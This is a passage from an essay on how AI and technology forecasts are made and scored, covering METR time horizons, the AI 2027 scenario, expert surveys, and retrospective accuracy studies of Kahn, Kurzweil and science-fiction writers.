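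In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast to about 2040. Her main reason was that she had come to think AI would transform the world soon after it could automate AI research, and that automating AI research would be easier than automating science as a whole, rather than any new estimate of the brain.

People still disagree about what Cotra's method was good for. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepted most of the criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for setting limits on the date of human-level AI. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that the hard part was estimating how much computing such an AI would need, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. That judgment is premature, because nobody can tell which anchor was closest until human-level AI exists and people agree that it does. Her forecast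 of algorithmic progress, however, was clearly wrong.

### From brains to tasks

Most forecasters now measure what AI can do, without reference to the brain. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mainly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. It then fits a curve to each model's results, showing how its chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a 12-hour horizon may take only minutes to finish a task that takes a person 12 hours.

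METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, nearly 14 times as long, so reaching it would take 3.8 doublings. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR calculated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have since estimated a doubling time of about four months. The institute's estimate is for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. For the whole period from 2019 to 2025, METR found a doubling time of about seven months.

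| Doubling time | Time to reach a working month | Date, counting from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 11 months | January 2027 |
| 4 months | 15 months | May 2027 |
| 207 days | 26 months | About April 2028 |

The three dates are only 15 months apart, even though the slowest doubling takes more than twice as long as the fastest. The gap would widen for a more distant target, such as a working year, which is another 3.6 doublings away. Those doublings would take about 10 more months at the fastest rate and two more years at the slowest.

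Kahn faced the same choice of baseline when he asked whether to project a country's long-run growth or its recent spurt. Forecasters may learn little about how companies train models now from models made before 2024, but leaving those out gives them fewer data points. Starting the series in 2023 instead of 2024 lengthens METR's estimate of the doubling time from 89 days to 131.

A more basic difficulty is that nobody can currently check the extrapolation. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. Those tasks therefore can't reliably measure almost all of the range from 12 hours to 167. To measure it, METR would need month-long tasks and skilled people to spend months doing them. Even then, a model that completes half of a set of well-defined, month-long programming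 tasks may still be poor at ordinary jobs, in which the goals are vague and colleagues change their minds.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, tries to connect the time horizon to an important event. Its model, described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters use time horizons to estimate how much effective computing such a system needs. Their model has the same structure as Cotra's, but it bases this estimate on METR's tasks instead of on comparisons with the brain.

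### The scenario and the expert panel return

The group is better known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in Kahn's manner that Kokotajlo, Alexander and others published in April 2025. It follows a fictional AI company month by month as its systems take over the research. It has two endings, one in which the leading developers keep racing and one in which they slow down.

The story was based on forecasts of when AI would become better at programming than an AI company's best engineers. One model extended METR's trend to a chosen horizon. The other estimated when AI would master a set of research engineering tests, then added time for everything the tests left out. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that helped write the forecasts, was the most cautious contributor and expected such systems in about 2032. Readers who knew only the story could easily miss this later date, because a scenario has to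 put each event in a particular month even if its authors disagree about the timing. Readers of *The Limits to Growth* had the same trouble with its standard run.

Expert surveys descend from RAND's Delphi method, though most omit the rounds in which panellists see one another's answers and reconsider. In 2023 AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. When the survey asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast and reacted to the wording, much as RAND's automation panel reached agreement after the experimenters narrowed its question.

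The Forecasting Research Institute comes closer to the original design by questioning a standing panel repeatedly. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) uses a demanding definition of AGI, or artificial general intelligence, under which the AI must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed. If it did arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who are people with excellent records in forecasting contests. Because these dates are conditional, the experts' two answers together give roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050, not 50 per cent.

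Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public, has questions on when two kinds of general AI will arrive. The weaker kind has to pass a short Turing test, do well in a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. The stronger kind has to pass a harder Turing test and assemble a complicated model car, so its date depends partly on robotics.

| Who, and when | What has to happen | Date |
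|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2005 | A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | One year's new computers have a billion times the power of all human brains | 2045 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI, including robotics | October 2032 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, January 2026 | AI outperforms the best engineers at AI companies | Late 2029 |
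| Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, January 2026 | The same | Early 2032 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

Much of the spread comes from the definitions. An AI could be an excellent programmer years before a robot could build the model car, so the first Metaculus date and the experts' 2050 could both be right. But the forecasters also disagree about what will happen. Kokotajlo expects AI that outperforms the best programmers to speed up research and bring the other abilities soon afterwards, while the experts' date allows for a long wait before those abilities arrive.

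### What probabilities and revisions add

Kurzweil predicts single years, usually without saying how likely they are. He made a public bet that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, which fixed the conditions in advance and gave him something to lose. But the bet shows only that he thinks he will probably win. If a computer first passes in 2031, nobody will know whether his method failed or he was slightly unlucky.

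Published probabilities can be checked in more detail, even before the date arrives. In 2022 Cotra gave transformative AI a 35 per cent chance by 2036, 50 per cent by 2040 and 60 per cent by 2050. Readers worked out that if it hadn't arrived by 2036, it would have a 23 per cent chance of arriving in the next four years, but if it hadn't arrived by 2040, it would have only a 20 per cent chance in the next ten. They asked why the chance fell so steeply. Cotra answered that spending on AI was rising too fast to last, so a boom that failed to produce the technology would be followed by slower progress. The readers still thought the drop too sudden, but they now knew that it depended on this assumption about spending.

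Revisions show which evidence a forecaster takes seriously. FutureSearch records that Kokotajlo's median moved to 2029 during 2025, because he had improved his models and progress had been slightly slower than he expected. Lifland's moved to about 2032. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* then moved the group's dates slightly earlier. According to a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog, one mistake in *AI 2027* was to overestimate how much AI was speeding up programmers in early 2025, because METR had not yet published a study in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

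A forecaster who moves the date every few months can avoid ever being proved wrong. Unless old versions stay public, with their dates and definitions attached, the latest forecast will always look reasonable. Moravec's account of 2004 is useful because anyone who reads it can see that his arithmetic held up better than his assumption about who would pay.

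## How accurate have the forecasts been?

Most reviewers have found that between a quarter and a half of the best-known futurists' forecasts came true. But estimates of Ray Kurzweil's accuracy range from 7 to 94 per cent. The result depends heavily on who assesses the forecasts, how they divide a paragraph into separate claims, and how late a prediction can come true and still count.

### Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations

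In 2002 Richard Albright tested the list of 100 technical innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had thought very likely by 2000. Muehlhauser describes his method. Eight judges with experience in a range of sciences rated each forecast independently on a five-point scale:

1. "Bingo": a remarkable prediction that came true.
2. "Okay": a good prediction that came true.
3. "Not Yet": it might still happen.
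4. "Oops": just wrong.
5. "What?": as in "What were they thinking?"

Albright averaged the judges' ratings and counted the roughly 45 per cent of forecasts with an average of 2 or lower as accurate. The judges gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, the use of computers throughout business, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. They gave their worst to mining with nuclear explosives, cheap missile defence, and human hibernation, which appears twice on the list.

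The scale combines two questions, whether a forecast came true and how impressive it was. If seven judges rated a forecast "Okay" and the eighth rated it "Not Yet", the forecast averaged 2.125 and failed. Muehlhauser doubted that the averaging affected the overall picture much, and a second marking supports him. The futurist Andy Hines marked the list alone, trying to be strict, and judged that 49 per cent of the innovations had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25 per cent were close. He had expected a better result, because he had estimated that his own and his colleagues' forecasts were about 67 per cent accurate.

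Kahn and Wiener's confidence is harder to judge. They wrote that for each innovation "a responsible opinion can be found to argue a great likelihood" of success before 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of these estimates. Muehlhauser concluded that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 forecasts to come true. If so, they were far too confident. For comparison, untrained people who say they are 90 per cent sure of answers to general-knowledge questions are usually right 70 to 80 per cent of the time.

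Muehlhauser was not sure of this reading, because many of the forecasts are so radical that it is hard to imagine anyone being nearly certain of them. Kahn and Wiener may have meant only that 90 to 95 of the innovations had a "great likelihood", perhaps 65 to 90 per cent each. They would then have expected roughly 60 to 85 successes, which is still more than came true.

Muehlhauser settled on the stronger reading because of a second list, of 25 "less likely" possibilities. Kahn and Wiener called these even-money bets "give or take a factor of five", or a probability of about 17 to 83 per cent. Muehlhauser reasoned that they must have thought everything on the first list more than 83 per cent likely. But one list can be less likely than another overall even if the probabilities of some items overlap, and Kahn and Wiener may not have compared the lists item by item. The milder reading seems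 at least as plausible, though Kahn and Wiener were overconfident on either reading.

### Kurzweil's scores

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, often in detail. In January 2010 he told a blogger that he had made 108 predictions for 2009. He considered 89 entirely correct and another 13 "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years, for a total of 94 per cent.

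By October, Kurzweil was counting 147 predictions for 2009 in the same book. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), he judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. He combined the first two groups to get an accuracy rate of 86 per cent.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, wanted a more independent judgment, so he divided the forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and asked online for volunteers to assess them. Eighteen people volunteered and nine did the work, producing 531 assessments, about three per statement. *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) reports that they marked 42 per cent true or weakly true and 46 per cent false or weakly false, and could not decide about the rest. A second group, recruited through a volunteering site called Youtopia, marked 30 per cent true or weakly true and 57 per cent false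 or weakly false.

In instructions printed in *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong told the volunteers to allow Kurzweil two extra years, until 2011, and not to penalise obvious predictions. He also told them not to give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt, and to ask whether somebody who believed the prediction in 1999 could have profited from it.

He repeated the exercise for 2019 with 105 statements and 34 volunteers. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results as 12 per cent true, 12 per cent weakly true, 10 per cent undecided, 15 per cent weakly false and 52 per cent false. The volunteers were unanimous on only five statements, all of which they marked false. The five included predictions of three-dimensional images in ordinary phone calls and a fully convincing virtual sense of touch.

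| Who did the scoring | What they scored | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 predictions for 2009 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 predictions for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 statements about 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 of the same statements | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 105 statements about 2019 | 24% | 67% |

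The 7 per cent figure comes from a programmer who checked Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions after seeing an article that cited the list alongside the 86 per cent claim. The Wikipedia list is a different sample, so strict marking may not explain the whole gap between the two figures. According to The New Atlantis, Alex Knapp reviewed the forecasts for 2009 in *Forbes* and also found most of them wrong. One of them was that advances in computing would have kept the economy growing, but in 2009 the world was in a deep recession.

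### How one prediction gets several scores

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 personal computers would come in many shapes and sizes and be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marked this correct, citing phones in shirt pockets, iPods worn as pins and health monitors woven into underwear, and argued that a "personal computer" need not be sold under that name. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, by the science journalist John Rennie, agrees about the shapes and sizes but quotes more of the passage, in which Kurzweil mentioned rings and earrings and said that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on or around their bodies. Few people did in 2009. A phone in a pocket also counts as embedded in clothing only if "embedded" means little more than "carried".

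He also predicted that three-dimensional chips, which have stacked circuits, would be in common use. In January 2010 he wrote that many or even most new chips were of this kind, but in October he claimed this only for certain types, such as image sensors. Rennie cited a market survey forecasting that stacked chips would make up about 25 per cent of the memory market by 2015 and only 6 per cent of the rest. Kurzweil quotes a similar forecast in his own essay, that chips using one important stacking method would have about 6 per cent of the whole market by 2015. The prediction counts as true if such chips only had to exist in 2009, but probably not if they had to be common.

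The deadline matters more for the translating telephone, which lets people speak to each other in different languages. Kurzweil conceded that nobody was selling one in June 2009, but noted that translation apps for smartphones had become popular by December, which would put the technology just inside the deadline. But he had predicted that people would commonly use it, and according to IEEE Spectrum, he admitted that one could quibble about how common it was. He also argued that his predictions were for decades rather than single years, so a prediction counted as essentially correct if the technology was only a few years away. Depending on how strictly it is judged, the prediction could be called false, partly correct or correct.

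Kurzweil applied his standard inconsistently. When critics objected that hardly anyone wore displays that projected images into the eye, he replied that he had never said they would be common. He had said "commonly" about the chips and the telephone, but he interpreted the word loosely.

Reviewers also have to decide what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. In the discussion of *Assessing Kurzweil*, one of the volunteers said he had marked the first statement false and the second true, which gives the passage a score of 50 per cent even though its only interesting claim was wrong. Dividing a passage can also lower its score, because a reviewer may count four errors instead of one when three claims depend on a fourth that turns out to be false.

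Kurzweil's defenders often say that he is right but early. Some of the software he expected in 2009, such as good speech recognition, arrived during the following decade. But this defence is hard to test, because most technologies stay in use once they exist, so almost any technological forecaster's score will improve if reviewers wait long enough. The defence would be stronger if the delays were regular. If he is always about ten years early, most of his forecasts for 2019 should be true by 2029. If everything takes twice as long as he expects, those forecasts should come true by about 2039.

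### Which methods did best?

In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) compared forecasts by the method used to produce them. Open Philanthropy, which also employed Muehlhauser, commissioned the study from the engineering firm Bryce Space and Technology and chose the documents, which included *The Year 2000*, *The Limits to Growth* and Gordon and Helmer's survey of experts for RAND. Mullins and her colleagues found 761 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead and were specific enough to assess. They managed to check 435 of them, usually against at least two sources.

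A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within a set margin on either side of the predicted date. The margin was 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and that date, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event took place between 1997 and 2003. If the forecaster had given a range of dates, the event had to fall within that range instead.

| Method | Successes | Rate |
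|---|---|---|
| Trend analysis with numbers | 38 of 80 | 48% |
| Trend analysis without numbers | 15 of 37 | 41% |
| Models | 41 of 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios and games | 40 of 133 | 30% |
| Expert judgment | 10 of 61 | 16% |

The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each. Mullins estimated that random guesses would succeed 21 per cent of the time and concluded that every method did better than guessing. That conclusion is too generous to the experts, whose figure is below 21 per cent. The figures for trends, models and scenarios are well above it. Her test could detect only methods that did worse than guessing, so passing it doesn't show that a method did better.

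The ranking supports Kahn's defence of extrapolation against scientists who trusted their own judgment. But it is hard to separate the effect of the method from the effect of the document in this sample, because all the trend forecasts without numbers came from a single NASA report and nearly all the expert forecasts came from Gordon and Helmer. A different expert panel might have done much better or worse.

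Mullins's rule also put Gordon and Helmer at a disadvantage because their experts' dates were widely spread. For a median date of 2000, half of the answers typically fell outside 1988 to 2024, but Mullins would count the forecast as a success only if the event happened between about 1989 and 2011. Even if the panel's probabilities had been exactly right, only about a third of such events would have happened in that period. A target of 50 per cent was therefore unreasonable, though Gordon and Helmer's result of 11 successes out of 61 was still poor.

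Some of the forecasts were also hard to interpret. One was that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had existed since 1942. Mullins's team assumed it had misunderstood the forecast.

*The Year 2000* had 12 successes out of 32 on this test, or 38 per cent. Mullins listed it under scenarios, although Kahn and Wiener also relied heavily on trends. *The Limits to Growth* had two successes out of three, but three forecasts are too few to judge the book or the World3 model behind it.

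Forecasters did worst on the economy, with 17 successes out of 91, compared with 56 out of 135 for population and 47 out of 128 for technology. Mullins found no clear difference in accuracy between forecasts for 10 years ahead and those for more than 20 years ahead. Her scoring rule partly explains this, because it allows an error of three years for a ten-year forecast and nine years for a thirty-year one.

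She also found that forecasters were as likely to be too late as too early. But her team could measure this only for the 236 forecasts of events that eventually happened. An event predicted for 1985 that still hasn't happened has no date to compare with the forecast, so the calculation leaves out some of the most overoptimistic forecasts.

### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how well thoughtful people forecast when they aren't famous for forecasting. He asked the firm Arb Research to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, often called the "Big Three" of science fiction. Arb used only their essays, interviews and other non-fiction, and found about a third of this material.

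Arb's scorers marked each prediction correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty from 1 (already well known) to 5 (not suggested by any existing trend). Most predictions had no date, so the scorers usually assigned one based on how far ahead the writer tended to look. The table gives the results Karnofsky reports in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* for predictions at least 30 years ahead. The percentages exclude ambiguous cases, and "difficult" means a rating of 4 or 5.

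| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Success rate | Success rate on difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% (1 of 17) |

In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use their telephone screens to study documents and read books. He also expected vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground. Asimov impressed Karnofsky most because his predictions were detailed and far from obvious. Clarke had a slightly higher score, but Karnofsky thought many of his correct predictions were only that progress would be unexciting. Heinlein got credit for predicting that people would not travel through time.

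Karnofsky concluded that the record was "fine". He saw the same pattern in the studies of Kahn and Kurzweil, where people made interesting predictions, got 40 to 50 per cent of them right, and often sounded far too sure. He argued that recent forecasts about AI deserve more trust than those of the three novelists, because the AI forecasters collected evidence, answered objections and stated probabilities, whereas the novelists were mostly giving casual opinions.

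Readers disputed this in the LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's article, and one questioned individual marks. Heinlein had written in 1949 that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years. Arb marked this incorrect because it took him to mean travel for ordinary people. Arb's data collector defended the mark by quoting the context, in which an elderly aunt has retired to the Moon. But he accepted a correction to another mark, and Arb changed its rating of Heinlein's prediction that one electronic brain would control all aircraft over a continent from correct to ambiguous.

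Another reader suspected that science-fiction writers keep their reputations partly because the futures they imagined have not come to look ridiculous. If so, Karnofsky's choice of writers favoured good forecasters after all. A third, johnswentworth, expected the serious modern reports to do somewhat worse than the novelists, because report writers care about looking respectable as well as being right. He gave examples of this concern from a nanotechnology report but had no scores to support the comparison.

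Someone also pointed out that the AI forecasts Karnofsky had in mind are much bigger claims than any in the sample. This objection is hard to answer. If a writer gets half of his predictions about telephones and spacecraft right, that doesn't mean a forecast that machines will take over scientific research has a 50 per cent chance of coming true.

### Why nobody can rank the forecasters

None of these studies has a good baseline. Muehlhauser pointed out that nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations were, so reviewers can't tell whether the two men knew more than their colleagues did. The random guess Mullins used as a baseline is a very low standard, because a planner in 1967 was choosing between Kahn and other informed people.

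In 1990 Kurzweil predicted that portable computers would connect people to international networks of libraries and information services. This is one of his best-known successes, but it was less original than it now seems. Rennie pointed to a rough precedent in France, where people were already using almost three million terminals in 1987 to look up telephone numbers and chat with strangers through a national service called Minitel.

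Differences in the difficulty of predictions can also reverse a ranking of forecasters. Suppose one forecaster makes 80 easy predictions and 20 hard ones, and gets 90 per cent of the easy ones and 20 per cent of the hard ones right. A second makes 20 easy predictions and 80 hard ones, and gets 95 per cent and 30 per cent right. The second is better at both kinds but scores 43 per cent overall, against 76 per cent for the first. Arb tried to allow for this by rating difficulty, but its scorers already knew the outcomes. China's rise as an economic power looks obvious now, but one of Armstrong's volunteers could not decide whether it had been obvious in 1999.

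Many of the predictions also depend on one another. If someone forecasts cheaper chips and then describes ten devices that use them, one correct judgment about chips can produce ten successes, so a sample of 100 predictions may contain far fewer than 100 independent tests. The forecasters are not a random sample either. Reviewers mostly chose them because they were famous, and a few early successes may make a bold forecaster famous.

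It may be more useful to sort forecasts by the kind of claim they make before judging them. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) proposed such a classification and applied it to five cases, including Kurzweil's book.

### The first results for the new forecasts

The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, by comparing the pace of real progress with the pace in the scenario. It first estimated that progress in 2025 was about 65 per cent as fast as the scenario predicted, and later revised this to "more like 75%". This measure is more informative than a count of correct predictions because it shows how far the forecast was out and lets readers adjust the later dates. The scenario was published in April 2025, so events it placed in April 2027 would happen in about May 2028 at 65 per cent of its pace, or about December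 2027 at 75 per cent.

The forecasters graded their own predictions, as Kurzweil did, but gave themselves a much lower grade. They also had to decide which measures of progress to include and how to combine them. The adjusted dates assume that the ratio will stay the same, although progress in the scenario speeds up sharply once AI takes over more of the research. If that feedback is weaker than the scenario assumes, actual progress will fall further behind.

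The Forecasting Research Institute reported evidence of the opposite error in 2026. Recent results on AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of what the systems can do, suggested that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Anyone can compare the experts' answers with public test results, so this evidence depends less on the graders' judgment. But the experts could underestimate test scores and still be right that AI will take decades to outperform most professionals at their jobs.

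*AI 2027* therefore predicted faster progress than occurred in 2025, while the Institute's typical expert has underestimated progress on benchmarks. A forecast between the two would have been more accurate than either so far. Both results cover only a short period and are weak evidence about what will happen if AI comes to do most of the research.

### What the scores say about each tradition

The scores don't clearly favour either tradition. Kahn and Wiener got about 45 per cent of their list right over 33 years, while Armstrong's volunteers gave Kurzweil 42 per cent over 10 years and 24 per cent over 20. Kahn and Wiener scored higher, but many of their entries were broad and all had the same deadline, whereas Kurzweil tried to describe daily life in particular years.

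The evidence of overconfidence is better, because it comes from comparing forecasters' results with their own claims, which requires no baseline. Kahn and Wiener expected more of their innovations to arrive than actually did, even on the milder reading of what they wrote. Kurzweil claimed 86 per cent accuracy for his 2009 predictions after the year had ended, when he could see what people were using, so he was too generous in judging the present as well as in predicting it.

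None of these scores tests the main claim of either tradition. Kahn could have been right about all 100 innovations and still be wrong that rich people will lose interest in growth. Kurzweil's successes with portable computers are evidence that he understood where consumer electronics were going, but very weak evidence that machines will soon improve themselves. The result of his $20,000 bet on the Turing test will be better evidence about his timetable for AI than the 277 statements that Armstrong's volunteers marked. But even if he wins, the bet will not show whether change speeds up afterwards.

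## Which errors are typical of each tradition?

Singularitarians tend to exaggerate how fast change is accelerating, to expect one cause to change everything else, and to predict dates that are too early. Futurists in the older tradition more often missed breaks in trends or left out people's ability to adapt. Forecasters in both traditions were too sure of themselves and confused what a technology could do with what people would do with it.

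### Errors that all long-range forecasters share

Kahn and Wiener were overconfident about their 100 innovations, and Kurzweil about his predictions for 2009. One cause is too much detail, since each added detail makes a forecast less likely to be entirely right. In *Disappointment in the Future* (2008), Yudkowsky went through Kurzweil's list for 2009 and asked where he had got all the "burdensome details". If a story has five independent details and each is 80 per cent likely, there is only a 33 per cent chance that all five are right, yet people often find a detailed story more convincing than a bare one. Kahn's scenarios and *AI 2027* have the same problem.

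*Futurism's Track Record*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws on many old predictions about technology. Futurists seem to have judged fairly well what would be possible, but they often expected it too soon. Like everyone else, they were bad at foreseeing long-term effects on society and at guessing which working inventions would sell. These are impressions, and the post says a systematic study would be welcome.

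One reader of the post gave airships as an example. Believers were right that airships could fly, and a prototype did so in the mid-nineteenth century. But writers also expected airships to capture cities and sink navies, and airships proved useless for both. They failed because of engineering details, such as frame strength and wind drag, that nobody could easily have known in advance.

Forecasts also tend to suit the people who make them. According to Rejeski and Olson, critics complained around 1980 that futurists' predictions fitted their existing policy preferences too conveniently. One critic dismissed *The Global 2000 Report*, a gloomy study that President Carter had commissioned, as "globaloney". The complaint applies equally to optimists, since a forecast of abundance suits anyone who opposes regulation.

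Forecasters also fail to predict important developments, and the scoring studies can't detect these omissions because they only score predictions that were made. A reader of *Futurism’s Track Record* thought missing home computers, the web, antibiotics and the fall of the Soviet Union was worse than predicting something that arrived late. Another replied that Murray Leinster had described networked home computers and something like a search engine in a 1946 story. But writers have published so much science fiction that some story will match almost any invention, and nobody in 1946 could have known which stories would prove accurate.

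### What a technology can do and how far people use it

Kurzweil expected that in 2009 people would dictate most text. In the discussion of *Disappointment in the Future*, some readers thought speech recognition still wasn't good enough. Another said very accurate software was already on sale, but most people found a keyboard more useful for everyday tasks. One reader counted six of Kurzweil's seven purely technical predictions as right, but only about five of the 24 that also depended on society or the economy.

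In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Columbia, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer an explanation for such gaps that separates four steps. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model, and innovation turns the method into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is its spread through society, which may require new laws, habits and kinds of organisation. A forecaster who watches only inventions will see rapid progress and may not notice how slow the later steps are.

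Electricity is their main historical example. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, reorganised the work, and changed how they hired and trained people. The productivity gains didn't show up clearly until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station opened.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades too. They cite a survey in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but most used it so little that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. These figures are now two years old, but they show that adoption can look much higher when measured by number of users than by hours of use.

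They also warn against judging usefulness by test scores. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10 per cent of candidates on the American bar exam, which mostly tests knowledge of the law. Skill at preparing a legal filing is much harder to test, because it takes judgment and lawyers can reasonably disagree about the right strategy. If the tasks that are easiest to test are also the easiest for AI, test scores will make AI look more useful than it is.

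Narayanan and Kapoor expect even slower adoption where mistakes are dangerous. A tool for predicting sepsis did well in tests by the American company that made it, but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which often meant the doctor had already spotted the problem.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, argues that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads and that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at the most cautious. While hospitals hesitated over official tools, doctors used ChatGPT on their own. The reply cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used it for clinical decisions. This shows that people can adopt AI without waiting for their institutions, but the figure has the same weakness as the 40 per cent figure, because it counts a doctor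 who asks one question a month the same as one who asks fifty a day.

The AI Futures Project argues more convincingly that slow diffusion may not matter. In its scenario, the most important users are AI companies, governments and the armed forces. AI companies are skilled at using their own models and face little regulation, so they could automate their research while most offices carried on as before. The project thinks the resulting superintelligence could then help remove obstacles to adoption elsewhere, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape.

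Programming is a good test of this because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They matched each programmer who began using an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

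| What they counted | Increase after adopting AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | More than 1,600% |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 30% |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work that people still have to do, such as reviewing code and deciding when to release it. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and this human work at only 0.25. At that elasticity, if the price of AI's output halved relative to that of human work, a company would use only about 19 per cent more of it for each hour of human work.

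The gain shrinks again when the software reaches the public. In four large app marketplaces, developers published more new apps overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them; the data are consistent with both explanations.

These results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view well, but they provide little evidence for or against the AI Futures Project's main argument. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, which includes most of the code inside AI laboratories. The forecasters also expect the largest effects only after AI has automated AI research. An excerpt from the 2026 reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* similarly argues that a technology can have gradual effects at first without being like earlier ones.

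In November 2025 the two groups set out their views together in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both expect continuous progress, but the AI 2027 group expects it to accelerate sharply when AI automates AI research, while the AI as Normal Technology group expects steady yearly improvement, as with earlier inventions. Evidence about how people use today's tools can't settle this disagreement, but it counts against the assumption that a new ability will change ordinary work within a year or two.

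### Stretching the data to fit the curve

Kurzweil's forecast of life expectancy is a clear example of making a trend look faster than it was. In 2001 he wrote that people had added a few days a year to the human lifespan in the eighteenth century and a couple of weeks a year in the nineteenth. He claimed that they were now adding "almost a half a year every year" and would be adding more than a year every year within ten years. At that point, a person's remaining life expectancy would rise each year.

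The programmer Dan Luu, who also gave Kurzweil the score of 7 per cent, checked the starting figure. Life expectancy was rising by about 0.2 years per year in the United States, 0.3 in the world, and 0.1 in the groups that already lived longest. The world figure was high mainly because poorer countries were reducing early deaths. Fewer early deaths are weak evidence of how long the healthiest people can live, so the lowest figure was the most relevant to Kurzweil's forecast.

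The starting figure makes a large difference. If the yearly gain doubles every ten years, as Kurzweil's forecast roughly requires, a gain of half a year grows to a full year in ten years. A gain of 0.2 years takes 23 years to get there, and a gain of 0.1 years takes 33.

The yearly gain wasn't doubling, however. Luu points out that life expectancy since 1950 had risen roughly in a straight line, with some slowing, and that anyone could have seen this in 2001 by plotting the figures. Kurzweil usually plotted long series, but here he relied on three rounded numbers from three centuries. American life expectancy rose by less than two years over the next decade. By 2016 he had moved the date of the breakthrough to 2029, which was 13 years away instead of ten.

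Singularitarians are especially prone to this error because their theory leads them to expect acceleration. They can easily mistake a straight line for the start of an upward curve, and may not look for evidence that the trend is slowing.

### Letting one cause explain everything

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts about politics and economics from nearly 300 experts over about two decades. He sorted the experts into "hedgehogs", who explained most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who drew on many smaller ones. The foxes forecast better, and the hedgehogs did particularly badly on long-range questions in their own fields.

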